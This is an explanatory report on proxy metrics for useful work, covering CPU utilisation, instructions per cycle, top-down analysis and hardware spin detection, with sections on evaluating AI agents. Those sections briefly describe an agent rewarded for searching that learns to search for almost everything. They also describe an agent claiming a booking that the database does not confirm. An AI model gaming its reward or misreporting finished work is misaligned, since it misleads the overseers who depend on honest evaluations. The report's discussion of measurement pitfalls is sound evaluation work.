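# Proxy metrics for useful work in computing systems and in AI evaluation

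## What useful work is, and why it is measured indirectly

A proxy metric is an easily observed quantity that people use in place of one they care about but cannot easily observe. Server operators and AI developers want to know how much useful work their systems do, meaning progress on the result the user wants, counted in units of that result, such as payments processed or bugs fixed. As proxies, operators measure how busy a server's processor is, and developers count the text a model writes and the requests it sends to other software. These measures often rise with useful work, but they can also rise when useful work does not.

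Two servers answer the same kind of request. Server A's processor is busy 80% of the time and the server handles 1,000 requests a second, while server B's is busy 95% of the time and the server handles 600. Server A does two-thirds more work, although ranking the servers by how busy they are would put B first. A uses 0.8 milliseconds of processor time per request, and B uses about 1.6. The busy percentage measures how much processor time each server uses, but it doesn't show whether B's extra time per request goes to slow code, waiting for data or repeating failed attempts.

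Even with a count of requests, anyone comparing A and B has to decide first what counts as a result. If half of A's answers are error pages, its useful total falls to 500, and B is ahead with 600. If B's requests are long searches and A's are small images, B's 600 may well be more work than A's 1,000.

### Basic terms

A thread is a sequence of instructions that the operating system schedules on a processor as a unit. A web server, for example, might give each incoming request its own thread. Threads often share data, and a lock lets only one thread at a time use a shared resource. If two threads each add £10 to a balance of £100 without a lock, both may read 100 and write back 110, losing one deposit. A lock prevents this by making the later thread wait until the earlier one has written its result.

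Utilisation is the share of time in which a system counts a resource as busy. The operating system runs an idle thread when a processor has nothing else to do, and Gregg (2017) explains in *CPU Utilization is Wrong* that CPU utilisation is the percentage of time the processor spends running other threads. If another thread runs for 100 milliseconds, all 100 count as utilised, regardless of what the thread achieved.

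The figure of 1,000 requests a second, by contrast, is a throughput. *Metrics of performance* (Lilja, 2009), a textbook chapter, defines throughput as the number of events in an interval divided by the interval's length. Throughput measures useful work only if the events are results the user wants. Instructions per second is also a throughput, but an instruction is not itself a result the user wants.

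A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For example, a model might handle "unhelpful" as "un", "help" and "ful". An agent is a language model that acts in a series of steps by calling tools, and each tool call is one request to outside software. An agent that books flights might make one call to search a timetable and another to write a reservation into the airline's database. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and their results.

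A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses flight booking to distinguish the trajectory, the record of what the agent did, from the outcome. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the closing message can disagree with one that queries the database about the same run. The guide's sample configurations list total tokens and tool calls separately from the graders, as metrics to track.

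### The semantic gap

Anyone who sees only low-level events has to work out what they mean for the task. Virtual machine researchers call the gap between the events and their meaning the semantic gap. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer that runs an operating system and its applications as if on real hardware. A smaller program beneath it, the virtual machine monitor, passes requests on to the real machine. A security service is well placed at this lower level because an intruder who takes over the operating system does not thereby gain control of the service. But the service observes disk blocks and processor activity rather than the files and users that the operating system works with.

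A service that runs below the operating system to detect tampering with the password file sees only writes to disk blocks. To work out which file a block belongs to, it must reconstruct some of the operating system's information about how files are laid out. Some of this reconstruction is manageable because many operating systems share the same basic concepts of threads, network protocols and file formats. It becomes much harder, and perhaps impossible, once an intruder modifies the operating system, because the service may then be interpreting events by rules that no longer hold.

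How much the gap matters depends on what the observer is trying to do. A service that logs a virtual machine's activity for later replay can work without information about files. Low-level evidence can also suggest what a program is doing if the observer already knows something about the system. A read from the blocks that hold passwords, followed by a burst of processor activity, may be a sign that somebody is cracking the passwords. The burst alone would look much the same if the machine were compressing a video.

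The observer could instead run inside the operating system, where files and users are visible. This would give it more context but make it less independent, because an attacker who controls the system can also turn off its logging.

The term originally described the distance between a virtual machine's events and an operating system's actions, but it can be extended to AI evaluation. There the low-level events are tokens, tool calls and processor time, and the evaluator has to work out from them whether, for example, a customer received the right refund. This gap is worse in one respect, because no format turns forty tool calls into progress on a refund, whereas a file system's format lets an engineer work out what a disk block is. Evaluation also involves the same trade-off between understanding and independence. An agent's own report is phrased in the terms of the task, but it comes from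 the party being examined. A database entry is better evidence, though a grader still has to know what the correct entry would be, including the passenger and the date.

### Three ways a proxy fails

A proxy may mislead because it counts activity that is not useful work, because the amount of useful work per unit of activity changes between conditions, or because people who gain from a higher number change their behaviour to raise it.

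Activity without work is easy to produce, even in a few lines of arithmetic. A calculation in *Metrics of performance* compares two programs that multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the products. The plain program does the arithmetic for every pair. The checking program first tests whether both numbers differ from zero and skips the pair if they do not, because a product of zero adds nothing to the sum. Let an addition take 5 clock cycles, a multiplication 10 and the test 4; let a cycle last 4 nanoseconds; and let one pair in ten be free of zeros. The average time per pair is then:

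- Plain program: 5 + 10 = 15 cycles, or 60 nanoseconds.
- Checking program: 4 + 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 5.5 cycles, or 22 nanoseconds.

The checking program reaches the same answer about 2.7 times as fast, but it looks far worse when measured in arithmetic operations per second. The plain program performs two operations every 60 nanoseconds, or 33 million a second, while the checking program averages 0.2 operations every 22 nanoseconds, or 9 million a second. Most of the plain program's operations are sums that could not affect the answer.

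Gustafson and Snell (1995), in *HINT*, compare using such rates to judging a runner by footsteps per second without asking whether the runner is getting closer to the goal. Similarly, a thread that repeatedly checks whether a lock is free, which programmers call spinning, executes instructions without advancing its task.

A proxy can also mislead when no activity is wasted, because the amount of useful work done per unit of activity can change. Suppose server A's new software encrypts every response, which doubles the processor time per request. At 80% busy, the server now handles 500 requests a second. The encryption is worthwhile, but an operator who still assumes that 80% busy means 1,000 requests a second will overestimate the rate by a factor of two.

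Changes in hardware can make a proxy less reliable. Gustafson and Snell recount that until about the mid-1970s, arithmetic on fractional numbers took so much longer than a computer's other operations that an algorithm with fewer of these calculations would usually finish sooner. Later machines spent more time moving data than calculating, so the number of calculations no longer predicted the running time. Instructions per second has a related weakness when used to compare different processors. One processor's branch instruction may only test a condition, while another's reduces a counter and then tests it, so the same number of instructions can involve different amounts of computation.

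A figure that tracks useful work quite well may stop doing so once people are rewarded for raising it. Computer buyers often choose by a few well-known performance figures, and Lilja describes how this pressures manufacturers to design machines around those figures or to influence how the figures are defined. In *New Computer Evaluation Metrics for a Changing World*, Patterson, Vahdat and Ma (2024) make the same complaint about benchmarks, the standard test programs for comparing machines. They say that because results affect sales, engineers work on the benchmark, and gains there may not carry over to real programs. People often call this pattern Goodhart's law.

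Agents are susceptible to this too. Anthropic warns that a developer who tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. A check made before the reward existed cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the data were sound at the time and the behaviour changed afterwards.

A proxy can avoid one of these failures and still have another. A processor's clock frequency is precisely defined and gives the same value each time it is measured, and *Metrics of performance* also classes it as free from manipulation by manufacturers. But it fails on the two properties that matter most to a buyer, because doubling the frequency need not double a program's speed, and the machine with the higher frequency is not always faster.

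### Why people use proxies all the same

Useful work can sometimes be measured directly. Gustafson and Snell built the HINT benchmark to do this. The computer finds the area under a curve by cutting it into ever narrower strips, and each cut gives a new upper and lower limit for the area. The benchmark defines quality as one divided by the gap between those limits. On a small grid, the gap shrinks from 136 of the 256 squares after the first cut to 64 after the fourth, so quality rises from about 1.9 to 4. The score is the improvement in quality per second, so operations that don't narrow the gap add nothing to it.

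This works because the problem has an exact measure of how good an answer is. The measure does not transfer to other problems, so exercising other parts of a computer in the same way requires a new problem with its own definition of quality. Legal memos and software designs have no such exact measure.

Proxies are easier to measure than useful work. The operating system already records how busy the processor is, as a by-product of switching between threads. According to Patterson, Vahdat and Ma, peak performance, the most arithmetic a chip could do in a second, remains the usual figure for new AI chips partly because it is easy to calculate, though it does not predict actual performance. *Metrics of performance* counts ease of measurement among the properties of a good metric, because people tend to leave a difficult metric unused or measure it wrongly, and a wrongly measured metric is worse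 than a bad one.

Proxy metrics are also available quickly. An engineer can see a processor's load within seconds and run an automated test after every change to an agent. Finding out whether users are better served takes longer. A developer can split real users between two versions and compare the outcomes, but Anthropic says a clear result takes days or weeks, and expert review of individual runs is slow and expensive. Someone has to decide whether to release the new version while these results are pending.

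Proxy metrics also appeal to a manager of a thousand machines, who will want to track them all in one column of numbers. A bank's payments and a broadcaster's video frames have no common unit, but both firms can measure the percentage of time their servers are busy. These percentages don't make the work itself comparable, but they let the manager notice when a machine that is normally 40% busy reaches 95%, which is often enough to justify a closer look.

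The real quantity may also become known too late or never. A bug fix can pass every test and be found a year later to have introduced another bug. Experts may disagree about whether a research summary is complete, and no later event will settle the question. If an agent advises a customer against a purchase, nobody observes how the purchase would have turned out. In these cases, an evaluator can only choose among proxies, some of which are closer to the result than others.

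How closely a proxy must track useful work depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Metrics of performance* gives the example of someone choosing between two computers for an afternoon of word processing, who can go by clock frequency because picking the slower machine does little harm. A company about to buy several hundred computers should use a better measurement.

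## Reading processor utilisation and instruction rates

CPU utilisation includes time the processor spends waiting for memory, because the operating system counts all time outside the idle thread as busy. A read from main memory takes perhaps a tenth of a microsecond, which is too short for the operating system to switch threads, so the waiting thread stays on the processor and the wait counts as busy time. When a thread reads from a disk, however, the operating system usually takes it off the processor and runs another. If no other thread is ready, the operating system runs the idle thread and utilisation falls.

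Monitoring programs such as Linux's top compute their percentages from totals that the operating system keeps. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CPU load* page, these totals are usually close to reality but sometimes untrustworthy because of how and when the kernel collects them.

### Waiting for memory

Processors contain hardware counters that record clock cycles and completed instructions. Dividing instructions by cycles gives instructions per cycle, or IPC. Gregg read these counters across a whole server for ten seconds and found 1,118 billion instructions in 1,434 billion cycles, an IPC of 0.78. That model of processor can complete four instructions per cycle, so an IPC of 0.78 is 19.5% of its top rate and does not mean that the processor was 78% busy.

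Gregg thinks most production servers spend most of their "busy" time stalled like this. Processor speeds grew faster than memory speeds until about 2005, and since then manufacturers have added more cores, which put more demand on memory. His rule of thumb is that an IPC below 1.0 probably means the program is waiting for memory, so larger caches or a better data layout will help. An IPC above 1.0 probably means the program is limited by the number of instructions it must execute, so the remedy is less code or a faster clock. He admits that he made up the 1.0 threshold from experience. He suggests setting a better one by running one test program limited by memory and one limited by calculation, then taking the midpoint of their IPCs.

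After hundreds of reader comments, Gregg qualified his claim that CPU utilisation is "wrong". He accepts that if nothing else can use a stalled cycle, the processor is in a sense fully occupied with waiting, and the percentage is "technically correct, but deeply misleading". It misleads because people infer from a high percentage that the processor is the bottleneck, when the bottleneck may be memory. He still considers the percentage wrong on processors that run two threads per core, because a second thread could use some of the cycles that the operating system has already counted as taken.

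### Utilisation as a guide to spare capacity

Utilisation is still useful for deciding how many machines a service needs. The aim is to avoid paying for idle machines without loading them so heavily that requests slow down. GitHub's *Breaking down CPU speed* (2024) describes an experiment to find this balance. Engineers sent a constant stream of real requests to a dedicated machine, then ran a program called stress to occupy more and more of its cores. Processor time per request rose with utilisation on every type of machine they tried. They could then choose an acceptable increase and read off the matching utilisation. On one type of machine, keeping the increase under 40% meant limiting utilisation to 61%.

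The extra load in this experiment was pure arithmetic, whereas real requests also involve input and output, as GitHub acknowledges, so the right ceiling for growing traffic might be somewhat different. The experiment also shows that processor time per request changes with load, so it's best to compare two versions of the software at similar loads.

GitHub gives two reasons for the slowdown. The first is that a lightly loaded processor can run its few active cores at a higher clock frequency, but it slows them as more cores become active and the chip approaches its heat and power limits. The second is simultaneous multithreading (sold by Intel as Hyper-Threading), which lets one physical core run two threads at once. The core appears to the operating system as two logical processors, but these share the core's arithmetic units and caches. The operating system tries to put one thread on each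 core first, so threads have to share only when the cores run out.

Long (2025), in *%CPU Utilization Is A Lie*, measured how far this distorts the percentage. He ran stress tests on a desktop processor with 12 cores and 24 logical processors, and compared the work done at each reported utilisation with the most the machine could do. At a reported 50%, it was already doing 60–65% of its maximum on a mixture of tests, 65–85% on whole-number arithmetic, and 80–100% on matrix arithmetic. An operator who saw 50% could therefore not double the load in any of these tests. The room for extra work ranged from two-thirds more at 60% of the maximum to none at 100%. With 12 matrix workers running, reported utilisation was 50%, and adding more workers raised it without increasing output. The clock speed added to the distortion by falling from 4.9 to 4.3 GHz as more cores became busy.

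The distortion is larger on chips with two types of core. The Eclectic Light Company's *What does Activity Monitor measure?* (2026) tested an Apple computer with ten fast cores and four slower, more efficient ones. Activity Monitor adds up the percentage of time each core is active and ignores each core's type and frequency. The article calculates from timed runs that one fast core would need about 84 seconds to compress a 22.6-gigabyte file and one efficient core about 600, although Activity Monitor would show 100% throughout in both cases.

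Utilisation works best for tracking one machine over time, while the hardware, software and kind of request stay the same. Even then, the operator needs to know how much work each percentage represents. Long advises finding the rate of work at which errors appear or delays become unacceptable, and reporting the current rate against that limit. This takes more effort than reading a percentage, and someone has to repeat the test when the software changes.

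### From instructions to running time

Since IPC can reveal stalls that utilisation hides, it is tempting to use it as the measure of speed instead. Whether that is safe depends on how IPC relates to running time. A program executes some number of instructions, each takes some average number of clock cycles, and each cycle lasts a certain time. Multiplying the three gives the running time:

time per program = instructions per program × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

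A program's running time equals the number of instructions executed, times the average cycles per instruction (CPI), times the seconds per clock cycle. The units cancel, so this is true by definition. Computer architects call it the Iron Law. CPI is one divided by instructions per cycle (IPC). Machine A's speedup over machine B is B's running time divided by A's. If both machines execute the same number of instructions at the same clock frequency, those terms cancel and the speedup equals A's IPC divided by B's. In that case, a machine with 20% higher IPC runs the program 20% faster.

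A program can become slower even as its instructions per cycle (IPC) rise, if it also executes more instructions. Suppose a program executes 10 billion instructions at an IPC of 1.0 on a 1 GHz processor, which completes a billion cycles a second. It needs 10 billion cycles and takes 10 seconds. A new version produces the same answer by executing 18 billion instructions at an IPC of 1.5. It needs 18 billion ÷ 1.5 = 12 billion cycles and takes 12 seconds.

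Ordinary optimisation can change the count by much more than this. Hager's *Why IPC (or CPI) is not a good performance metric* compares two versions of a loop that adds two long lists of numbers. The vector version uses instructions that each operate on several numbers at once, and needs 19 instructions for 32 additions. The plain version needs 7 instructions for every addition. The lists are too long for the processor's caches, so memory limits both versions to about 3.4 billion additions a second. They therefore finish at the same time, but at 2 GHz the vector version has an IPC of about 1 and the plain version about 12, summed over all the cores. Intel's *CPU Metrics Reference* similarly warns that converting code to vector instructions usually raises CPI, even where it makes the program faster.

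Hager accepts IPC as a fair measure when the same compiled program runs unchanged on different processors. By the identity, the comparison also requires equal clock frequencies or a correction for the difference. A program with several threads may execute a different number of instructions from one run to the next, even when the compiled code is unchanged.

### When the hardware changes the instruction count

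Alameldeen and Wood (2006), in *IPC Considered Harmful for Multiprocessor Workloads*, tested how much this matters. They simulated a chip with eight 5 GHz processors and ran four commercial programs (a database, a Java business application and two web servers) and four scientific ones on it. They then changed one part of the hardware at a time and calculated the speed-up twice, once from IPC and once from running time. They measured running time as cycles per transaction for the commercial programs and cycles to complete the main loop for the scientific ones.

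The first experiment enlarged the cache that the eight processors share, starting from 256 kilobytes. The table gives results for four programs, with 1.00 meaning no change. The last column is the change in the number of instructions, calculated from the identity by dividing the IPC ratio by the running-time speed-up.

| Program | New cache size | Speed-up by running time | Speed-up by IPC | Implied change in instructions |
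|---|---|---|---|---|
| fma3d (scientific) | 16 MB | 1.13 | 0.72 | down 36% |
| apache (web server) | 16 MB | over 5 | about 3 | down about 40% |
| mgrid (scientific) | 2 MB | 1.68 | 1.92 | up 14% |
| jbb (Java application) | all sizes tested | same as by IPC | same as by running time | almost none |

An architect who used only IPC would have concluded that the larger cache made fma3d 28% slower, when it made the program 13% faster. For apache, IPC showed a gain but understated it by almost half. Three of the other programs behaved like apache and one like jbb, so IPC was reliable for two programs out of eight. Other hardware changes led to errors too. When the simulated processors could look further ahead for instructions to execute, fma3d's IPC more than doubled while the program ran only about 50% faster. The errors generally grew with the number of processors.

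The instruction count varies because threads affect one another's timing. A larger cache may let one thread get its data sooner and reach a lock before another. The operating system then schedules the threads differently, and they may spend more or less time in the idle loop, in system code or in loops that wait for a lock. Waiting loops are short and run quickly, so they raise the average IPC. If a hardware improvement removes much of the waiting, the program can finish sooner with a lower IPC.

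These were simulations of a machine that nobody had built, with only eight programs, and some measurements covered as few as 100 transactions. The errors may differ in size on current hardware, but their cause remains because multicore processors are now standard.

### Why leaving out the unproductive instructions did not help

Researchers had tried several ways to repair the metric by leaving out instructions that do no useful work, but Alameldeen and Wood found problems with each.

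Some studies counted only the program's own instructions and ignored those of the operating system. For a web server, this method would discard most of the useful work along with the waste, because a web server spends most of its time reading files and sending data over the network, which the operating system does for it. System code made up 87% of the instructions executed by Apache and 80% of those executed by the other web server.

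Leaving out the idle loop is difficult in the Solaris operating system, because the loop consists of hundreds of lines of code spread over several functions. Excluding it would also make little difference, because the programs were idle for less than 5% of their running time.

Locks are harder to judge. Programs build locks from atomic instructions, which read and change a value in one indivisible step. The Java application contained 320 of these, nearly all in its own code, so finding every lock loop would take a lot of work. Removing the loops would also change how the program runs and hide the benefit of any hardware designed to make locks faster. Alameldeen and Wood add that atomic instructions were under 1% of those executed, and conclude that excluding them would not close the gap. This last argument is weaker than the others, because a thread waiting for a lock can spend most of its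 time on ordinary reads and comparisons, so the number of atomic instructions is a poor measure of waiting. The next section covers the methods later researchers built to detect spinning.

Researchers can instead record the instructions from one run and replay them on each simulated machine. This keeps the instruction count constant, so IPC and running time agree. But it also forces every machine to follow the first one's order of events, which might never occur on the new hardware. Replay therefore cannot test a design meant to change how threads interact.

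### Work-related metrics

Alameldeen and Wood recommended measuring time per unit of work, or units of work per unit of time, instead of counting instructions. The unit could be a request for a web server or a transaction for a database. They recommend letting the system warm up, then timing a fixed number of units. If one design completes 2,000 transactions in 8 seconds and another takes 10 seconds, the first is 25% faster, regardless of how many instructions each executed.

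Scientific programs have no transactions, but many repeat one main loop, and an iteration of that loop can serve as the unit of work. If a program has no such loop, the experimenter can choose a point that every run must reach and time each run up to it. Timing a fixed number of instructions is common, but it can stop two machines at different points in the program, after different amounts of work.

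Work-related metrics depend on the chosen unit of work being typical of the whole program. Small differences in timing can also change which transactions a system executes during a test, so results vary between runs. Alameldeen and Wood therefore repeated their simulations and reported confidence intervals. A work-related metric doesn't show why one design is faster, and the two researchers left open how to break down a multithreaded program's running time by cause.

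### Top-down analysis

Engineers who want those causes now often use top-down analysis, which Yasin (2014), in *A Top-Down Method for Performance Analysis and Counters Architecture*, developed at Intel. It relies on the idea of a pipeline slot. A processor breaks instructions into smaller steps called micro-operations. The front end of the processor fetches and decodes instructions, and the back end carries out the micro-operations. If the front end can pass four micro-operations to the back end in each cycle, the core has four slots per cycle. The method assigns each slot to one of four categories:

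- Retiring: the slot held a micro-operation that the processor completed and kept.
- Bad speculation: the processor guessed wrongly which way a program would branch, and the slot went on work it had to discard or on recovering from the mistake.
- Front-end bound: the slot was empty because the front end had nothing to deliver, although the back end was ready.
- Back-end bound: the slot was empty because the back end could not accept more, often because it was waiting for data from memory.

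If each instruction becomes one micro-operation, 50% retiring on this processor means an IPC of 2, and Gregg's IPC of 0.78 would be about 20% retiring. The top-down method also breaks down the remaining 80%, whereas a programmer using Gregg's rule of thumb can only infer that memory is responsible. Intel's *Top-down Microarchitecture Analysis Method* (2024) gives an example function in which 17.8% of slots were retiring, 64.2% were lost to memory, 7.4% to bad speculation, 2.2% to the front end and 8.4% to other limits in the back end. The best place to start is how this function uses memory, because even a perfect fix for the front end could recover very little.

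Counts of cache misses or stalled cycles can exaggerate lost work, a problem that counting slots avoids. Modern processors execute instructions out of order, so they can often do other work while a read from memory is pending, and the miss then causes no delay. Writing for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, the processor designer Richard Sites calls counting such events a mistake that he made around 1990 and that others have repeated ever since. Similarly, if two of the four slots are empty in every cycle, a cycle count can show the processor as 100% stalled when it is using half its capacity.

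Intel also publishes the retiring percentages it expects in the busiest parts of well-tuned programs: 10–30% for server software, 20–50% for desktop software and 30–70% for scientific computing. The ranges are based on a limited set of programs in Intel's laboratories. Even so, Gregg's 20% is unremarkable for a server, though far below the theoretical maximum of 100%.

A high retiring percentage does not guarantee useful work either. Yasin notes that a program with many retiring slots may still speed up considerably if a programmer rewrites it with vector instructions, as in Hager's loop. The instructions completed by a thread spinning on a lock also count as retiring. The method does not predict how much faster a program will run after a fix, because another bottleneck may then limit its speed.

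Simultaneous multithreading also complicates these figures. Intel gives the example of two logical processors that share a core, each completing 1,000 instructions in the same 4,000 cycles. Adding both sets of counts gives 8,000 cycles for 2,000 instructions, a CPI of 4, although the core completed one instruction every two cycles. Comparing IPC figures therefore requires knowing whether each describes a logical processor or a physical core.

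### The order in which to check the figures

The first figures to check are throughput, measured in units of the result, and the time each request takes. Low throughput may only mean that few requests are arriving, in which case nothing is wrong. If requests are queuing, the next figure to check is utilisation. If utilisation is low, the threads are probably waiting for something outside the processor, such as a disk, another service or a lock that puts waiting threads to sleep, and IPC will not help to identify the cause. If utilisation is high, IPC is informative as long as the engineer also calculates the number of instructions per request.

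The two servers at the start of the report show why both figures are necessary. If both run at 2 GHz, server A's 0.8 milliseconds of processor time per request is 1.6 million cycles, and server B's 1.6 milliseconds is 3.2 million. If A has an IPC of 1.0, it executes 1.6 million instructions per request. If B also has an IPC of 1.0, it executes twice as many instructions, and the engineer should look for slower code or repeated attempts. If B executes the same 1.6 million instructions as A, its IPC is 0.5, and top-down analysis can show why the slots were lost.

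In *Seeing through hardware counters*, Filanovsky and Sane describe a case at Netflix. The company moved a service to servers with three times as many virtual processors and expected each one to handle about three times as many requests. An automatic system added or removed servers to keep average utilisation near 55%. Throughput per server rose by only about 25%, and requests took over 50% longer on average. The requests were spread evenly, yet about one server in eight had much lower utilisation than the rest. Hardware counters showed that a slow server needed almost three times as many cycles per instruction as a fast one. The comparison was fair because both ran the same software on similar traffic.

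The cause was two unrelated variables that usually sat in the same 64-byte block of memory. Whenever one core wrote to the first variable, other cores had to reload the whole block before they could read the second. Moving the variables apart eliminated the slow group, but each server still handled only about 150 requests a second, against a goal of 250. Many threads were now competing to write to the first variable. Once the engineers stopped those writes, throughput at the same 55% utilisation target reached about 350 requests a second, 3.5 times the new servers' initial rate.

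## Telling a spinning processor from a working one

A thread spinning on a lock can keep its processor as busy as a thread handling a customer's request, and it may even complete more instructions per cycle. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to check what the instructions achieve or count the finished work.

### How a spin lock works

A simple spin lock is one word of memory that contains 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a thread holds it. A thread that wants the lock takes these steps:

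1. Read the word.
2. If it contains 1, jump back to step 1.
3. If it contains 0, write a 1 and fetch the old value, using a single atomic instruction.
4. If the old value was 1, another thread got there first, so jump back to step 1. If it was 0, the thread now holds the lock.

The holder releases the lock by writing a 0. Step 3 has to be atomic because two threads can both read a 0 at the same moment. Only one of them gets a 0 back from the atomic instruction, and the other goes back to waiting.

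*Lockmeter* (Bryant and Hawkes, 2000) reports that the Linux kernel of the time needed as few as two instructions to acquire a free spin lock and one to release it. If another thread holds the lock, the waiting thread keeps reading the lock word until the holder writes a 0 to it. This loop is fast because the waiting processor keeps a copy of the word in its own cache. *Unlocking Energy* (Falsafi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2016) found that such a loop completed one read, one test and one jump per cycle on an Intel server. That is about three instructions per cycle, nearly four times the rate Gregg measured across a whole server.

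A thread can instead block, which means the operating system suspends it until the lock is free. The thread then leaves the processor, as it usually does when it reads from a disk. A blocked thread adds nothing to utilisation, but it is slow to resume. Falsafi and colleagues found that a sleeping thread took at least 7,000 clock cycles to start running again after the wake-up call, while a spinning thread could take over a free lock in about 280. Many locks therefore spin briefly and then block.

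### What the counters show while threads wait

Suppose eight threads run on eight processors and need the same lock for everything they do. One thread holds the lock and works at 1 instruction per cycle (IPC), while the other seven spin at an IPC of 2. All eight processors are 100% busy, and together they complete 1 + 7 × 2 = 15 instructions per cycle, but only the lock holder's 1 instruction per cycle is useful. A single thread on an otherwise idle machine would do the work just as quickly.

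The table compares this case with other ways of waiting. The blocking row excludes the time the operating system takes to suspend and wake threads.

| Threads and way of waiting | Utilisation | Total IPC | Useful IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, no waiting | 12.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Eight threads, plain spin loop | 100% | 15 | 1 |
| Eight threads, spin loop with pause | 100% | about 2.5 | 1 |
| Eight threads, blocking | 12.5% | 1 | 1 |

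Pause is an instruction on Intel-type processors that delays the next pass of a spin loop. The table uses the 4.6 cycles per instruction that Falsafi and colleagues measured for a loop containing pause. At that rate, the eight processors average about 0.3 instructions per cycle (IPC) each, and an engineer who followed Gregg's rule of thumb would suspect memory when the problem is the lock. Loops that try the atomic instruction on every pass are slower still, at up to 530 cycles per instruction in the same study. Spinning can produce almost any IPC, so it can't be identified from IPC alone.

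### A definition that hardware can check

Programmers can mark the lock loops in their own code, but they can't easily do this for software they did not write, and some waiting loops don't look like locks. Li, Lebeck and Sorin (2006), in *Spin Detection Hardware for Improved Management of Multithreaded Systems*, looked for a definition that requires no knowledge of the program. They define a thread as spinning between two moments if it meets two conditions:

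- The thread's observable state is the same at both moments. This state consists of the processor's registers, which are its small internal stores for values, and the memory locations the thread used in between. One register holds the address of the current instruction, so the thread must be back at the same instruction.
- No thread on another processor saw any change that the thread made to this state in between.

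Without the condition about other processors, a thread that sends a useful signal could count as spinning. It might set a shared variable to 1, which signals another thread to start work, and then set the variable back to 0. The first thread's state would be the same as before, even though the other thread had started.

Despite the semantic gap, the definition can identify some threads that are making no progress, because a thread that has changed nothing and had no effect on anything else can't have advanced any task. But it doesn't catch all of them, since a thread can change a great deal of memory without getting closer to a result.

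Li and colleagues designed a circuit of less than a kilobyte that checks these conditions as the processor completes each instruction. It has three parts:

- **Backward branches.** Every loop has to jump back at some point. The circuit keeps the addresses of the 16 most recent backward jumps, and when the processor completes one of them again, it has gone once round a loop. The circuit needs several addresses because one loop may sit inside another, as with the jumps from steps 2 and 4 of the spin lock.
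- **Silent stores.** A store is an instruction that writes to memory, and a silent store writes the value that was already there. A failed attempt to take a lock, for example, writes a 1 over a 1. If a store does change a value, the circuit clears its list of jumps and starts again. Processors share memory but not registers, so a pass with only silent stores cannot have shown another processor any change.
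- **Register buffer.** When an instruction changes a register, the circuit records the register's number and old value. It deletes the entry if a later instruction restores that value. If the buffer is empty at the end of a pass, every register is as it was at the start.

A thread waiting for the spin lock reads a 1 into a register that already contains a 1 from the previous pass. The thread makes no stores, the buffer stays empty, and the circuit counts the pass as spinning. Once the holder writes a 0, the next read changes the register and the thread leaves the loop.

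The circuit misses some waiting that a programmer would call spinning, because many locks count their attempts so they can block after a set number, and the count changes a register on every pass. Li and colleagues argue that these loops usually stop soon, so missing them does little harm when the aim is to free a processor. In two test programs, their circuit found nearly all the spinning instructions. A software method that monitored only the lock library missed many, because the programs also waited on ordinary variables in their own code.

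### Useful IPC

Li and colleagues used their detector to correct IPC. Useful IPC is the number of non-spinning instructions completed per cycle. In the example with eight processors, it would be 1 instead of 15.

The tests ran on a simulated machine with 1 to 16 processors. In one test, all threads competed for a single lock to raise a shared counter to 100,000. Total instructions increased with the number of processors, while useful instructions stayed the same. On two scientific programs, fma3d and water-spatial, useful IPC rose in proportion to speed, while ordinary IPC rose far more than speed did.

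Useful IPC was a worse guide to the performance of a web server, rising between 8 and 16 processors while performance fell. The server ran more threads on the larger machine, and the operating system executed more instructions to decide which to run next. This scheduling code changes memory, so it doesn't count as spinning, but it doesn't serve web pages either. When the researchers counted only the instructions in the server program's own code, IPC followed performance almost linearly.

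That correction is hard to apply in general. Li and colleagues already had the performance figures, so they could see that something was wrong and check whether their correction had worked. The correction also excludes all operating system instructions, an approach Alameldeen and Wood had already rejected for web servers.

Detecting spinning can also recover some of the wasted time. Li and colleagues simulated two processors running two programs, each with two threads. When a thread had repeated a spin loop a set number of times, the hardware interrupted it and made it yield the processor to another thread. A limit of 10,000 repetitions worked best, with a speed-up of 16.4% over letting threads spin without a limit. With four threads sharing two processors, another thread was often ready to run. A machine with a processor for every thread would benefit less.

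The researchers also calculated the share of time a processor could spend in a low-power mode while its thread was spinning. On 16 processors, this was 52% for fma3d, 57% for the web server and 13% for a Java server. Some of this time would not have appeared as utilisation, because the idle loop in Solaris, the operating system used in these tests, also spins.

### Spinning in virtual machines

Virtual machines make spinning worse because the operating system inside one cannot detect when the virtual machine monitor has paused some of its processors. For many locks in Solaris, for instance, a waiting thread spins if the lock's holder is running on another processor, because the wait should be short, and may block otherwise. In a virtual machine, Solaris may record the holder as running when the monitor has paused the holder's virtual processor. The waiting thread then spins for a lock that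 the holder cannot release until its processor resumes.

In *Hardware Support for Spin Management in Overcommitted Virtual Machines*, Wells, Chakraborty and Sohi (2006) simulated a virtual machine with 24 virtual processors on a chip with 8 real ones, so three virtual processors took turns on each real one. They varied the length of a turn from 10 to 200 microseconds and kept the work constant. The Apache web server on Solaris took more than 2.5 times as long with 200-microsecond turns as with 10-microsecond ones. A database executed 2.2 times as many instructions for the same transactions, and nearly all the extra instructions belonged to the operating system.

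Locks caused only part of this waste. In Solaris, one processor also often interrupts another and then loops until the hardware confirms delivery, which can take a long time if the receiving processor is paused. Linux does this less often, and most of the programs tested on it wasted far fewer instructions.

Very short turns would limit the spinning, but they give each virtual processor little time to use the data it loads into the cache before the next one replaces that data. The database had 20% fewer misses in the smallest cache with 200-microsecond turns than with 10-microsecond ones, even though it executed more than twice as many instructions.

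Wells and colleagues therefore proposed keeping longer turns and ending a turn early if the virtual processor is spinning. Their detector is simpler than that of Li and colleagues. It counts the distinct stores in each block of 1,024 completed instructions. Two stores are distinct if they differ in address or value. A block with fewer than eight distinct stores counts as a spin, because a waiting loop changes very little.

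This rule mistakes some array searches for spinning. A program looking for a name in a long list may keep its position in a register and write nothing to memory until it finds the name. But it reads a new address for each entry, whereas a spinning thread keeps reading the same few. For user programs, where most long searches occur, the detector also requires the thread to read fewer than eight distinct addresses. Inside the operating system, it counts only stores.

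The detector worked well in simulation. With turns of 100 microseconds, the Zeus web server executed 3.15 times as many instructions without the detector as with it. On a mixture of programs that contained no spin loops, the detector raised about 130 false alarms in over a billion instructions. Wells and colleagues found no spin that it missed, though they say its accuracy is hard to establish precisely.

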